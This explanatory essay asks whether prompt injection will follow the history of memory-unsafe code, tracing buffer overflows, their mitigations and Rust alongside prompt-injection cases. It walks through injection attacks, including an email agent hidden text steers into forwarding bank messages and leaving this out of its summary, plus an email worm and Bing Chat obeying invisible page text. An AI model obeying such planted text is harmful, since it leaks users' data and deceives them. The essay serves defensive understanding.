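# Will prompt injection follow the path of memory-unsafe code?

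## What are memory corruption and prompt injection, and why are they compared?

Memory corruption is a type of software flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Specialists have known of it since at least 1972, and attackers were using it to take over computers by 1988. Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An attacker supplies text that makes the model act against the wishes of its user or developer. The term dates only from September 2022.

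Security engineers often compare memory corruption and prompt injection because in both cases an attacker sends input that should be treated as data, and the machine acts on it as an instruction. Memory corruption also has a long history, with decades of partial defenses followed by programming languages that prevent it. If the two problems are similar enough, that history may help predict what happens with prompt injection.

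### How an overflow takes over a program

A running program keeps its working data in memory, which is in effect a long row of numbered bytes. To hold text from outside, such as a user name, the program sets aside a block of fixed size called a buffer, often in a region of memory called the stack. When one function (a self-contained piece of the program) calls another, the processor stores a return address on the stack so that it can resume at the right place when the called function finishes. If the buffer is also on the stack, the outsider's text is only a few bytes from the return address.

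*Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, by Aleph One, gave the classic demonstration of memory corruption in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1996. A C function has a 16-byte buffer and fills it with a standard routine that copies until it reaches a zero byte, without checking whether the destination has room. The input is 255 copies of the letter A. The first 16 fill the buffer, the next four overwrite a saved value that the program uses to locate data on the stack, and the four after that overwrite the return address. Computers store a capital A as hexadecimal 41, so the return address becomes 41414141. When the function finishes, the processor tries to fetch its next instruction from that address, which lies outside the program's memory, and the program crashes.

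But an attacker who chooses the input can also choose the return address. Aleph One next replaced the A's with machine instructions and overwrote the return address with the location of the buffer. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the buffer and runs the attacker's instructions. In the tutorial, they open a shell, a command prompt from which the attacker can do whatever the compromised program had permission to do. Each step is ordinary behavior for the processor. Memory stores both instructions and text as bits, and on the machines Aleph One was writing about, nothing marked the bytes on the stack as text that must never run.

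An overflow is one of several forms of memory corruption. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a thesis on processors with built-in memory protection, defines memory safety as the property that every access stays within authorized bounds and reaches an object that is still live. An overflow breaks the first condition, and a use-after-free breaks the second. In a use-after-free, the program frees a block of memory but keeps its address and uses that address later, when the block may hold something else. An attacker who controls the new contents can make the program treat false data as its own, sometimes including the record of which function to run next.

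Whether such mistakes are possible depends largely on the programming language. C (introduced in 1972) and C++ (1985) let the programmer manipulate memory directly, so forgetting to check the length of an input can corrupt memory, as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, explained in 2023. These languages are called memory-unsafe because they do not themselves prevent such corruption. Memory-safe languages, such as Java and Rust, prevent it through rules and checks, except in code explicitly marked as exempt. A Java version of Aleph One's function would stop with an error at the seventeenth byte.

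James P. Anderson described a memory corruption flaw in 1972, the year C appeared, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) points to the passage, which describes an operating system routine that moved information between the system's memory and a user's without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system with their own code and take control of the machine. The passage concerns unchecked addresses rather than an overlong string, but both flaws let an attacker overwrite memory and run their own code.

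Sixteen years later, the attack became public when someone released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988. The self-copying program reached thousands of machines, and Spafford analyzed it within weeks in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988). One way it got in was through fingerd, a background service that reported who was logged in to a machine. Fingerd read each request with a C routine that had no bounds check. The worm sent 536 bytes, more than the buffer could hold, and the excess changed the return address to point back into the buffer, which now contained instructions for opening a shell. This worked on VAX computers, but on Sun machines the service crashed because the worm's author had not prepared a matching version. Spafford added that experienced C programmers already knew such routines were hazardous but kept using them.

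Aleph One's tutorial then explained the method clearly enough for any patient reader to use it. Shostack + Friends Blog credits that open discussion with prompting the defenses later built into compilers and operating systems.

### How an email takes over an assistant

A language model takes text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. It adds that token to the text and predicts again, until it has produced an answer. All the text the model works from at one time, whoever wrote it, is its context window. Early developers assembled this text in the simplest way, by writing an instruction and pasting the user's input after it.

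On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to translate a sentence from English to French. The sentence was an order to ignore those directions and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again when Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He argued that this was a security exploit, not just a curiosity, because companies were already building products on such prompts. Within days, strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, to publish a threat against the president.

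In these cases of direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application and usually harms its developer. An attack can do more harm when the target is an agent, a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to send a given message to a given address, and the software around it carries out the request.

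Suppose someone asks an email agent to summarize the morning's mail. The model's context window contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The agent calls its mail-reading tool, and the software adds the text of a dozen new messages to the context. One is from a stranger, who has used white type on a white background to hide a request to whatever assistant is handling the mailbox. The stranger asks it to find recent messages from the user's bank, forward them to an outside address, and leave this out of the summary. The model then continues a text that contains requests from the developer, the user and the stranger. Whether it follows the stranger's request depends on its training and on the wording. If its next output is a call to the forwarding tool, the software uses the user's access to send the bank's messages, and the user receives a summary of the other eleven emails.

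The agent here is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Nobody stole a password, and no program malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the application and only leaves text where the model will read it. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which lists data theft through an email assistant as a threat and demonstrates a similar attack. The test application could read and send email and look into an address book. An incoming message contained instructions, written in English, that made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them. Other assistants could then read it in turn, so the message was a worm. The mailbox was a mock-up with prepared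 content, so the demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work against a real product. Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, which followed invisible instructions in a web page that the user had open.

Attackers have since taken up the idea. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. This is evidence of attempts, not of successes. But five security experts interviewed that month for *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* (Boero, 2026) said that even the best models could not yet fend off such attacks.

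### Why people compare the two

The usual argument for comparing them starts with how computers store instructions and data. Nearly all computers follow a design that John von Neumann described in 1945, in which a program's instructions and data share one memory. Eric Lawrence, who works on browser security at Microsoft, traced memory attacks to this design in *AI Injection Attacks*, a 2025 post on his blog, text/plain. He saw the same mixing of instructions and data in an AI agent that mistakes a web page's content for instructions from its user.

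Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) give the fullest version of the comparison in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In the standard design, a token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it, and no tamper-proof label records whether it came from the developer or from a stranger. Pant and colleagues compare this shared space of embeddings to the shared memory of a von Neumann machine. They compare attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step, to the program counter, which holds the address of the processor's next instruction. They pair filters that screen prompts for attacks with the early mitigations for memory corruption, and they list the counterpart to memory-safe languages as "open".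 Their paper also contains a mathematical proof about the limits of defenses inside the model, but they say explicitly that the analogy is explanatory and plays no part in the proof.

Other writers place both flaws in a longer history of systems that mix control signals with data. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, begins with the American telephone network, which signaled changes of state with a 2600-hertz tone on the same line that carried the conversation. A customer with the right whistle could produce the tone, and the network would act on it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise presents prompt injection as the newest case of control and data sharing a channel with no structural boundary between them. It cites similar connections drawn by the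 security writer Bruce Schneier and by the designers of StruQ, a defense against prompt injection.

Before anyone compared prompt injection to memory corruption, Willison compared it to SQL injection, an attack on websites that build database queries by joining strings. A visitor types a fragment of the query language SQL into a form, and the database executes it. Parameterized queries fix this cleanly by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. The choice of comparison therefore affects what people expect, which is a known kind of fix if they think of SQL injection and a long period of partial fixes if they think of memory corruption.

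David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, grants that prompt injection looks at first like both older flaws, but objects that a language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. The study of prompt injection is also less mature. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) observes that an expert asked to describe a buffer overflow will list its components, but one asked to describe a prompt injection will recite the text of an example.

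### Managed and removed

A class of flaw is *managed* when it persists but mitigations keep the losses tolerable. A mitigation makes a flaw harder or less profitable to exploit but doesn't make exploitation impossible. For example, if the processor won't run instructions stored on the stack, Aleph One's attack fails as written, but the overflow still happens and the attacker still controls the return address.

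A class of flaw is *removed* when a design makes it impossible outside a small, marked part of the system. In Rust, for example, programmers can bypass the memory checks only inside blocks labelled "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. Removing a class of flaw takes an architectural change, which is a redesign that rules out the flaw or its harmful effects whatever the input.

The phrase "or its harmful effects" matters a lot for prompt injection. If the email agent has no tool that can send data out of the mailbox, the stranger's paragraph may still mislead the model completely, and the summary may be wrong, but the bank's messages stay in the mailbox. Developers can therefore aim for a model that planted text cannot steer, or for a system in which steering the model gains the attacker little, and they can achieve the second without the first.

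A class of flaw can also be eliminated in some systems and persist in others. CSET described programs in Java, Python and Rust as largely free of memory safety errors, but the same explainer counted billions of existing lines of C and C++, probably more than the available experts could ever repair. A company can write a new service in Rust and run it on an operating system written mostly in C. The service's own code is then free of the flaw outside the blocks marked unsafe, but the flaw is at best managed on the machine as a whole. The same could happen with prompt injection, with some people using new agents that cannot forward a bank's messages on a stranger's instructions while others still use older assistants with full access to the mailbox.

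## Why did memory corruption outlast decades of mitigations?

Memory corruption outlasted decades of mitigations because nearly all of them act after the memory error has occurred. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) divides an attack into stages. First, a bug makes a pointer (a stored memory address) invalid, either because the pointer runs past the end of its object or because the program has freed that object. The program then reads or writes through the invalid pointer, and the attacker uses this to change something useful, such as a return address. In the classic attack, the program later jumps to the changed address and runs code that the attacker chose.

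A defender can interrupt this sequence at any stage, but only a check on the pointer stops every kind of memory corruption attack. Researchers built tools that added such checks to existing C programs, but the checks slowed the programs too much for vendors to adopt them. Vendors instead mostly defended the later stages, where an attacker who is blocked on one route can often take another.

### Stack canaries

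The first mitigation to spread widely protected the return address. In *StackGuard* (1998), Crispin Cowan and colleagues modified a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The modified compiler made each function put a value called a canary between its buffers and its return address, and check the canary before returning. An overflow like Aleph One's fills memory in order, so it can't reach the return address without overwriting the canary. If the check finds that the canary has changed, the program stops instead of jumping to the attacker's instructions. The program can pick a random canary each time it starts, to keep attackers from writing the correct value back.

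An intern wrote the StackGuard prototype in a few days, in fewer than 100 lines, according to Cowan's *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective*. Microsoft added the same defense to its compiler in 2003. GCC, the main compiler for Linux, eventually adopted an IBM version called ProPolice, which also rearranged a function's variables so that an overflowing buffer would damage fewer of them.

The 1998 StackGuard paper described its technique as one that "virtually eliminates buffer overflow vulnerabilities". Cowan (1997) had been more cautious in a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq the previous December. StackGuard stopped most of the attacks from the past year that Cowan had been able to obtain, but it protected only the return address, so an attack on the Perl programming language that never touched that address got through.

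Attackers soon concentrated on what the canary didn't cover. In 1999 someone using the name Emsi got past it by corrupting a different saved value on the buffer's side of the canary. Others moved to the heap, where programs keep data that outlives a single function and where a stack canary offers no protection. Some bugs also let an attacker write directly to a chosen location without touching the canary.

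### Non-executable memory and code reuse

Canaries did not address the mixing of code and data in the von Neumann design, but non-executable memory did so directly. The operating system divides memory into blocks called pages and gives each page permissions, which the processor enforces. In the full version of the scheme, a page can be writable or executable but never both. Outside input has to go on a writable page, so a jump into that input causes a fault and the program ends.

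In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a Linux patch that made only the stack non-executable. Intel's x86 processors could not yet make a page readable without also making it executable, so the patch relied on an older feature that divided memory into large segments. Attackers could get around it by putting their instructions on the heap. The PaX project then extended this protection to the rest of memory on Linux, and AMD and Intel added a permission bit for each page. Microsoft began using the bit in 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, under the name Data Execution Prevention. Mac OS X and OpenBSD supported the scheme too, according to Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues in *Return-Oriented Programming*.

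The rule stopped the attack in Aleph One's tutorial wherever it applied fully, but it could not apply fully everywhere. Web browsers, for instance, translate scripts into machine code while a page is open, so they need memory they can write to and then execute.

But attackers had an alternative, the code reuse attack, before the defense was finished. Solar Designer was also the first to suggest it, in 1997. A running program already contains a lot of executable code. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, which includes functions for running commands and changing files. An attacker can overwrite the return address with the location of one of these functions and supply the function's inputs in the rest of the overflow. The processor then runs only legitimate code from an executable page.

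In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, Shacham (2007) gave two reasons why chipmakers and operating system vendors invested in non-executable memory even though they knew attackers could bypass it by reusing existing code. Such attacks seemed limited to calling one function after another, without the branches and loops of a real program. It also seemed possible to weaken attackers further by removing the most dangerous functions from the C library.

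Shacham then showed that both beliefs were wrong. The attack in that paper calls no functions. It uses fragments of two or three instructions that end in a "return", the instruction that takes the next address off the stack and jumps to it. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of fragment addresses, so that each fragment's return jumps to the next fragment. With enough fragments for arithmetic, memory access and branching, the attacker can carry out any computation. Shacham called this return-oriented programming.

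Removing functions from the library doesn't help, because many of the fragments occur in the compiled code by accident. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length and have no marks between them, so a processor that starts reading one byte late reads different instructions. Shacham compared this to English without spaces, in which "the address" also contains "head". A search of one version of the C library found thousands of usable fragments. Roemer and colleagues later built the same kind of attack for SPARC processors, whose instructions all have the same length, so variable-length instructions make the attack easier but aren't necessary.

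Roemer and colleagues noted that return-oriented programming made less difference on ordinary computers. Attackers had known since 1999 how to use a short stretch of reused code to make a page executable through the operating system, and could then run injected instructions as before. The technique mattered most on devices that do not allow such changes, such as the iPhone and one model of American voting machine.

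Non-executable memory worked as intended. The hardware separated code from data, so injected bytes on protected pages did not run. But a return address is itself data, and it determines which code runs next. Attackers who could change that address through an invalid pointer could redirect the program without adding any code. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that no policy can stop the attack at its last stage, because a program has to be able to run its own code.

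The same problem could arise in a language model system. Suppose an email agent labelled every incoming message as data and never obeyed commands in them. A stranger's message could still do harm if the agent sent a payment or a document to an address it took from that message.

### Randomization and leaked addresses

To reuse a program's code, an attacker needs to know where it is. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) places the program's libraries, stack and heap at random positions, usually when the program starts. A jump to a wrong address normally crashes the program. PaX offered randomization on Linux by 2003, and Windows adopted it with Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Cowan stressed that randomization and non-executable memory depend on each other. Without randomization, attackers know where to find code to reuse. Without non-executable memory, they can inject their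 own code, pad it with a long run of harmless instructions, and jump to anywhere in that run.

Randomization makes each attempt at an attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose the system uses *n* random bits to choose one of 2^*n* equally likely positions, and chooses again after every wrong guess. Each guess then succeeds with probability *p* = 1/2^*n*. Let *E* be the expected number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability 1 − *p* it is wrong and the attacker has to start over. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p* = 2^*n*. With 16 bits, the attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average.

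If the memory layout stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 32,768 guesses, half as many as when the layout changes after every guess. Changing the layout each time therefore adds no more protection than one extra random bit.

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, attacked an Apache web server by guessing memory addresses, after adding a buffer overflow to it. The server ran on Linux with non-executable memory and PaX randomization, which left 16 bits to guess. When a wrong guess crashed one of Apache's processes, the server started another with the same memory layout. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810. Conditions favored the attacker, since the two computers shared a fast local network and the server ran up to 150 processes at once.

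Adding random bits makes guessing much slower. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 random bits available. At the pace of their experiment, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years on average and crash hundreds of billions of processes, which an administrator would probably notice. But the first guess can still be right. An attacker who makes a single guess against each of 65,536 machines with 16-bit randomization can expect to take over one of them.

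The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns nothing except that a guess was wrong, but many bugs reveal more. Standard randomization moves a whole library as one block, so the distances inside it stay the same. If one function is 20,000 bytes from the start of the library and another is 95,000, an attacker who learns that the first is at address *X* knows that the second is at *X* + 75,000. The attacker can locate everything else in the library the same way, whether the system used 16 random bits or 40.

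Szekeres and colleagues argued that an attacker can make any memory corruption bug leak a memory address. Getting that address back from a remote server used to be hard. Browsers, PDF viewers and office programs made it easier because they run scripts. An attacker's script can read the leaked address on the victim's machine and adjust the rest of the attack to match. Szekeres and colleagues listed six exploits from 2011 and 2012 against software including Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. All six combined a leak with code reuse to defeat both address randomization and non-executable memory, and five used scripts.

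### Control-flow integrity and data-only attacks

Even if attackers can find the code they want, a defender can restrict where the program may jump. Control-flow integrity checks each jump whose destination comes from memory, and stops the program if the source code doesn't allow that destination. A canary is a weak, partial version of this, since it guards only the return address. Roemer and colleagues wanted wider use of full control-flow integrity because its designers could prove that it prevented attackers from redirecting a program, with overhead they thought many applications could tolerate.

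Apple added a related defense to the iPhone in 2018. Its A12 chip could attach a cryptographic signature to a pointer that leads to code and check the signature before using the pointer. An attacker who overwrites the pointer also needs a valid signature for the new value. Apple wrote in *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) that this made exploits much more complex, but acknowledged that the defense's original version had a timing flaw that let an attacker work out a valid signature.

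A data-only attack avoids these checks by changing the program's data and leaving its control flow intact. Szekeres and colleagues gave the example of a program that stores whether the current user is an administrator. An overflow changes an ordinary user's stored value from "false" to "true", so the program's own test passes and it carries out the privileged operation. The attacker has not injected code or changed a return address, and every jump is one the programmer wrote, so canaries, non-executable memory and control-flow integrity have nothing to detect.

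Attacks of this kind are older than the defenses. In the 1997 Bugtraq discussion, the security researcher Steve Bellovin recalled that the first buffer overflow he knew of was in an early version of Unix from the 1970s, whose login program kept the "logged in" flag next to an input buffer.

Data-only attacks are hard to rule out because the importance of a variable depends on what the program is for. A single bit may record a screen color or grant control of the machine. A defender who can't tell these apart has to protect every variable, which comes close to enforcing memory safety throughout the program. The hijacked email agent is more like a data-only attack than like Aleph One's attack. The agent calls a legitimate forwarding tool in the normal way, and the stranger has only influenced which messages it sends and to whom.

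### Allocators, sandboxes and memory tags

Later defenses protected the heap, where use-after-free attacks take place. The allocator is the code that hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. A use-after-free attack usually needs a different kind of object to take over the freed block, so a hardened allocator keeps different kinds of object apart. Apple introduced a hardened allocator for the iPhone's kernel, the core of the operating system, in iOS 15 (2021), and another for other programs in iOS 17 (2023). These allocators separate memory only in pages of 16 kilobytes. They make confusion between different kinds of object much harder, but an attacker can still exploit two small objects in the same group.

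Sandboxes limit what an attacker gains when an attack succeeds. Since its release in 2008, Google's Chrome browser has run risky code in processes with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over one of them needs another flaw to take over the computer. Contestants still exploited Chrome four times at hacking contests in 2012. Its developers later isolated websites from one another as well. *Memory safety* (2020), published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says this huge effort had "just" kept the developers ahead of attackers and was reaching its limits. A process is the smallest unit they can isolate, and on Android every extra process makes the phone more likely to close other apps. Some components also serve many sites at once. For example, one process, written in C++, handled network traffic for all sites, so a flaw there was critical.

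Memory tagging comes closer to checking the invalid pointer itself. Arm, whose designs underlie most phone processors, published its Memory Tagging Extension in 2019. It gives each block of memory a small tag, and a pointer to the block carries the same tag. The processor compares the two on each access and reports a mismatch. If neighboring blocks have different tags, an overflow from one into the next fails. If the allocator changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, an access through an old pointer fails too.

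The protection depends on keeping the tags secret, so it has some of the same weaknesses as randomization. A tag has only 16 possible values, so a random guess is right one time in 16, although a wrong guess can crash the program. Attackers may also be able to learn a tag. Researchers did so on Google's Pixel phones by observing the effects of instructions that the processor runs ahead of time and then discards, and could then bypass the protection in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Arm's design also had a faster mode that reported errors late, giving an attacker a short time to act. Google had offered tagging on Android only to people who joined its program for users at special risk, so most owners of these phones did not have it on.

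### What the 70% figures count

Memory corruption remained a large part of the security problem despite these mitigations. In July 2019, Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* attributed to memory safety issues about 70% of the vulnerabilities that the company fixed and entered in the public CVE catalogue each year. That proportion had hardly changed for more than a decade.

Chromium published the same rounded figure, 70%, in May 2020 from a different count. Of the 912 bugs rated high or critical that had affected the Stable version of Chrome, the one most people use, since 2015, about 70% were memory safety problems. Half of those were use-after-free bugs.

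Both companies counted flaws that were found and fixed, not attacks or losses. They also reported memory-safety bugs as a share of all flaws, which can stay at 70% while the number of flaws rises or falls. The figures are therefore a poor test of exploit mitigations such as canaries and randomized memory layouts, which leave the bug in the source code to be counted when somebody finds it. The flat trend is stronger evidence about code review, training and automated analysis, which are meant to prevent bugs or catch them early. Microsoft had invested in all three, and the share of memory-safety bugs stayed the same.

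In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, twenty-one specialists from universities and industry attributed about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities to memory corruption, in every major operating system and browser they considered, for more than two decades. They argued that mitigations tend to fail in the long run because they are incomplete or probabilistic. Control-flow integrity blocks only some attack techniques, while randomization and memory tagging rely on secrets that an attacker can guess or leak.

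### How much harder exploits became

Mitigations did make attacks more difficult. In 1996 a single overflow was enough to run an attacker's instructions. The exploits of 2011 and 2012 also needed a leak and reused code, and an attack on Chrome had to escape the sandbox as well. Apple reported in 2025 that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded, and that the only system-level attacks it saw came from mercenary spyware, which private companies sell mainly to governments. These attacks use chains of several exploits that cost millions of dollars, and they target very few people. Apple has managed the flaw for most iPhone owners, though its control over which apps people can install probably helped, along with memory mitigations.

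In September 2025, Apple tried again to make memory corruption harder to exploit with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is on by default in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It uses hardened allocators to separate different kinds of object, and an improved form of Arm's tagging to separate small objects of the same kind. It checks tags immediately, and Apple designed the processor so that tags do not affect the instructions it runs ahead of time. It protects the kernel and more than 70 other system processes.

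Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to adapt exploit chains that attackers had used against earlier devices, but could not rebuild any of them, even by substituting new bugs. Attackers had usually repaired a broken chain by replacing one memory bug with another, so this was a substantial result, though it came from the company selling the phones. Apple published a chart of six such chains, each of which the new system blocked at several steps. Apple conceded that the system does not stop some flaws, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block and so never reaches memory with a different tag, but considered them extremely rare.

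An outside test followed within eight months. Apple had extended the system to Macs with its M5 chip, and in May 2026 the security company Calif announced what it believed to be the first public macOS kernel exploit on such a machine. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) called getting around the new protection the real achievement. The data-only attack combined two flaws and gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Calif found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May.

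The attacker in this test already had an account on the Mac. Spyware usually has to get into a phone from outside first, so the result does not show that someone could rebuild one of Apple's six chains. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* (2026), published after Apple had fixed the two flaws, describes one as a leak of leftover kernel memory and the other as a type confusion, in which the kernel treats one kind of object as another. Calif also described the protection as a mesh of overlapping filters that blocks many classes of flaw, and considered modern attacks on Apple's kernel among the hardest tests available for AI.

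The speed of the work is harder for Apple to dismiss. Anthropic's AI model Mythos Preview helped Calif's researchers, and it found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types. The researchers thought that getting past a new mitigation still took human expertise.

Calif expects AI systems to find so many new bugs that some will inevitably get past even advanced mitigations. A defense that works by making exploits expensive also weakens when skilled labor gets cheaper. Apple spent five years building this mitigation, and a small team with an AI model found a way around it on a Mac in less than a week.

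## How did memory-safe languages remove the flaw, and how much of it is gone?

Languages that prevent overflows are older than C, and a working one reached customers 25 years before the Morris worm. In the early 1960s the British computer scientist Tony Hoare designed a compiler for the language ALGOL 60 at Elliott Brothers, a computer manufacturer. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that the first principle of the design was security, meaning that nothing a programmer wrote in the language should be able to make the computer "run wild". So each time a program used a numbered element of an array, the compiled code checked the number against the array's lower and upper bounds.

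Elliott delivered the compiler in the middle of 1963. Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off to make finished programs run faster. They unanimously said no, because they already knew how often these errors occurred in real use and that missing one could be disastrous. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that by 1980 language designers and users had still not learned this lesson. He added that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such checks would long have been illegal.

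Bounds checks stop overflows but not use-after-free. Java, released in 1995, prevents use-after-free with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees only the blocks of memory the program can no longer reach. Programmers never free memory themselves, so a program can't be left with the address of a freed block. Java, Python and similar languages removed memory corruption from a great deal of application software, although the software that runs these programs is often written partly in C or C++.

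A garbage collector takes up memory and processor time, and it may interrupt a program at an awkward moment. These drawbacks matter little in a payroll system but much more in an operating system kernel, a browser engine or firmware (software built into a device to run its hardware), which also need direct control over memory. The Google engineer Jeff Vander Stoep explained in *Rust in Android* (2025) that Java and its relative Kotlin complement Android's low-level languages but can't replace them. So the software with the most privileges and the most exposure to hostile input stayed in C and C++.

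### How Rust does without a garbage collector

Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, moves most of the work into the compiler. Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the memory at a point the compiler has already worked out, so it doesn't have to search for unused blocks as it runs.

Other parts of the program can borrow the value, which means holding a reference to it without owning it. A value can have many borrowers, but as Red Hat Research Quarterly explains, none of them may outlive the owner, since that would allow a use-after-free. Rust also forbids changing a value while other code is borrowing it. The compiler's borrow checker enforces both rules, and a program that breaks either one does not compile.

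Here is a four-line case that the borrow checker rejects:

```
let mut sizes = vec![120, 45, 300];
let first = &sizes[0];
sizes.push(80);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a growable list of three numbers. The next line borrows the first number, and the line after that adds a fourth. If the list's block of memory is full, the program has to copy the list into a bigger block and free the old one. `first` would then hold an address in freed memory, and the last line would read from it. An equivalent C++ program compiles, and may seem to work for years if the list rarely has to move. Rust's compiler rejects the Rust version because that code changes the list while `first` is still in use. Swapping the last two lines fixes the error because the borrow then ends before the list changes.

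These checks add no work while the program runs. Array bounds are harder to check, because the compiler often can't determine which index a program will use, for example when the index comes from an incoming message. In those cases Rust checks the index at run time, as Elliott's compiler did, and an out-of-bounds access such as `sizes[7]` stops the program. An attacker may still be able to crash a service this way, but a crash is much less useful to them than control of the machine.

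### What "unsafe" blocks permit

Some necessary code can't satisfy these rules. A driver has to write to particular hardware addresses, and a Rust program that calls a C library depends on code the Rust compiler doesn't check. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, a programmer can follow raw pointers, which the borrow checker does not track, and call functions that are safe only under conditions the compiler can't verify. Rust still checks ordinary borrows and array accesses inside the block.

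Programmers normally wrap an unsafe block in a function that is meant to be safe whatever its callers do. According to Vander Stoep, about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

The protection therefore depends on the unsafe code and the compiler being correct. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) described several flaws that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found with an AI-powered scanner. The standard library provides safe functions to nearly every Rust program, but much of it is built on unsafe code. Some of that code relied on caller-supplied functions or the operating system to behave correctly. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger the flaw.

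Compilers have bugs too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which uses language models to find errors that automated tools usually miss, presents a five-line program in safe Rust that reads freed memory. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reported that the borrow checker had accepted such programs since April 2019, that the bug was still open on 3 December 2026, and that about 178 similar issues were also open.

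Anthropic did not class this bug as a security vulnerability in the traditional sense, which seems right. Someone who can only send input to a Rust program can't exploit it unless the programmer wrote that unusual pattern. But the bug does show that dangerous code is not quite confined to the parts of a program marked "unsafe".

### Android's falling share

Android gives the best long-run evidence of what these languages do to a large existing system. Its developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019, when memory safety problems made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google (2024) put the share at 24% five years later. Vander Stoep, who counted both Google's own code and third-party open-source code, found that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Android then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google's developers were adding slightly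 more Rust than C++.

Rust accounts for only part of the improvement. Much of the new memory-safe code was in Java and Kotlin, and Google was also working to make its C and C++ code safer over the same period. Google acknowledged that the C and C++ work might explain why the results were better than its simulation had predicted.

Surprisingly little of the old code had to be replaced. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, and Google had decided that it did not need to discard or rewrite it.

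### Why it is enough to write new code safely

Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. When programmers add a feature in C++, they also add flaws. People find and fix some of those flaws over the following years, so code gets safer with age if nobody changes it much. If new features are written in a memory-safe language, the old flaws keep disappearing and few new ones replace them.

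Google modeled this as exponential decay. Let *D*₀ be the density of flaws in new code, and let *L* be the average time a flaw survives. The density after *t* years is then

*D*(*t*) = *D*₀ · e^(−*t*/*L*).

Google calculated that five-year-old code has a density between 3.4 and 7.4 times lower than that of new code. The lower figure uses flaw lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues, and the higher one uses lifetimes from Android and Chromium. If *R* is the ratio between new and five-year-old code, then *R* = e^(5/*L*), so *L* = 5/ln *R*. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the flaws to disappear, is *L* · ln 2, or

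*h* = 5 · ln 2 / ln *R*.

With *R* = 3.4, the half-life is about 2.8 years and the average lifetime is 4.1 years. With *R* = 7.4, the half-life is about 1.7 years and the average lifetime is 2.5 years. Google's simulation used an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which matches the result for the higher ratio.

Suppose a company has 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws in its C++ and writes all new code in Rust from today. Without rewriting any of the old code, it would have between about 135 and 295 flaws left after five years, and between about 20 and 85 after ten. A new line of C++ contains several times as many flaws as a five-year-old line, so a team with limited time does better to stop writing new C++ than to translate its existing code.

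Teams switch to memory-safe languages gradually. Google's simulation assumed a ten-year transition in a codebase that doubled in size every six years. In the simulation, the amount of memory-unsafe code kept growing, but the number of memory safety vulnerabilities fell sharply by the end.

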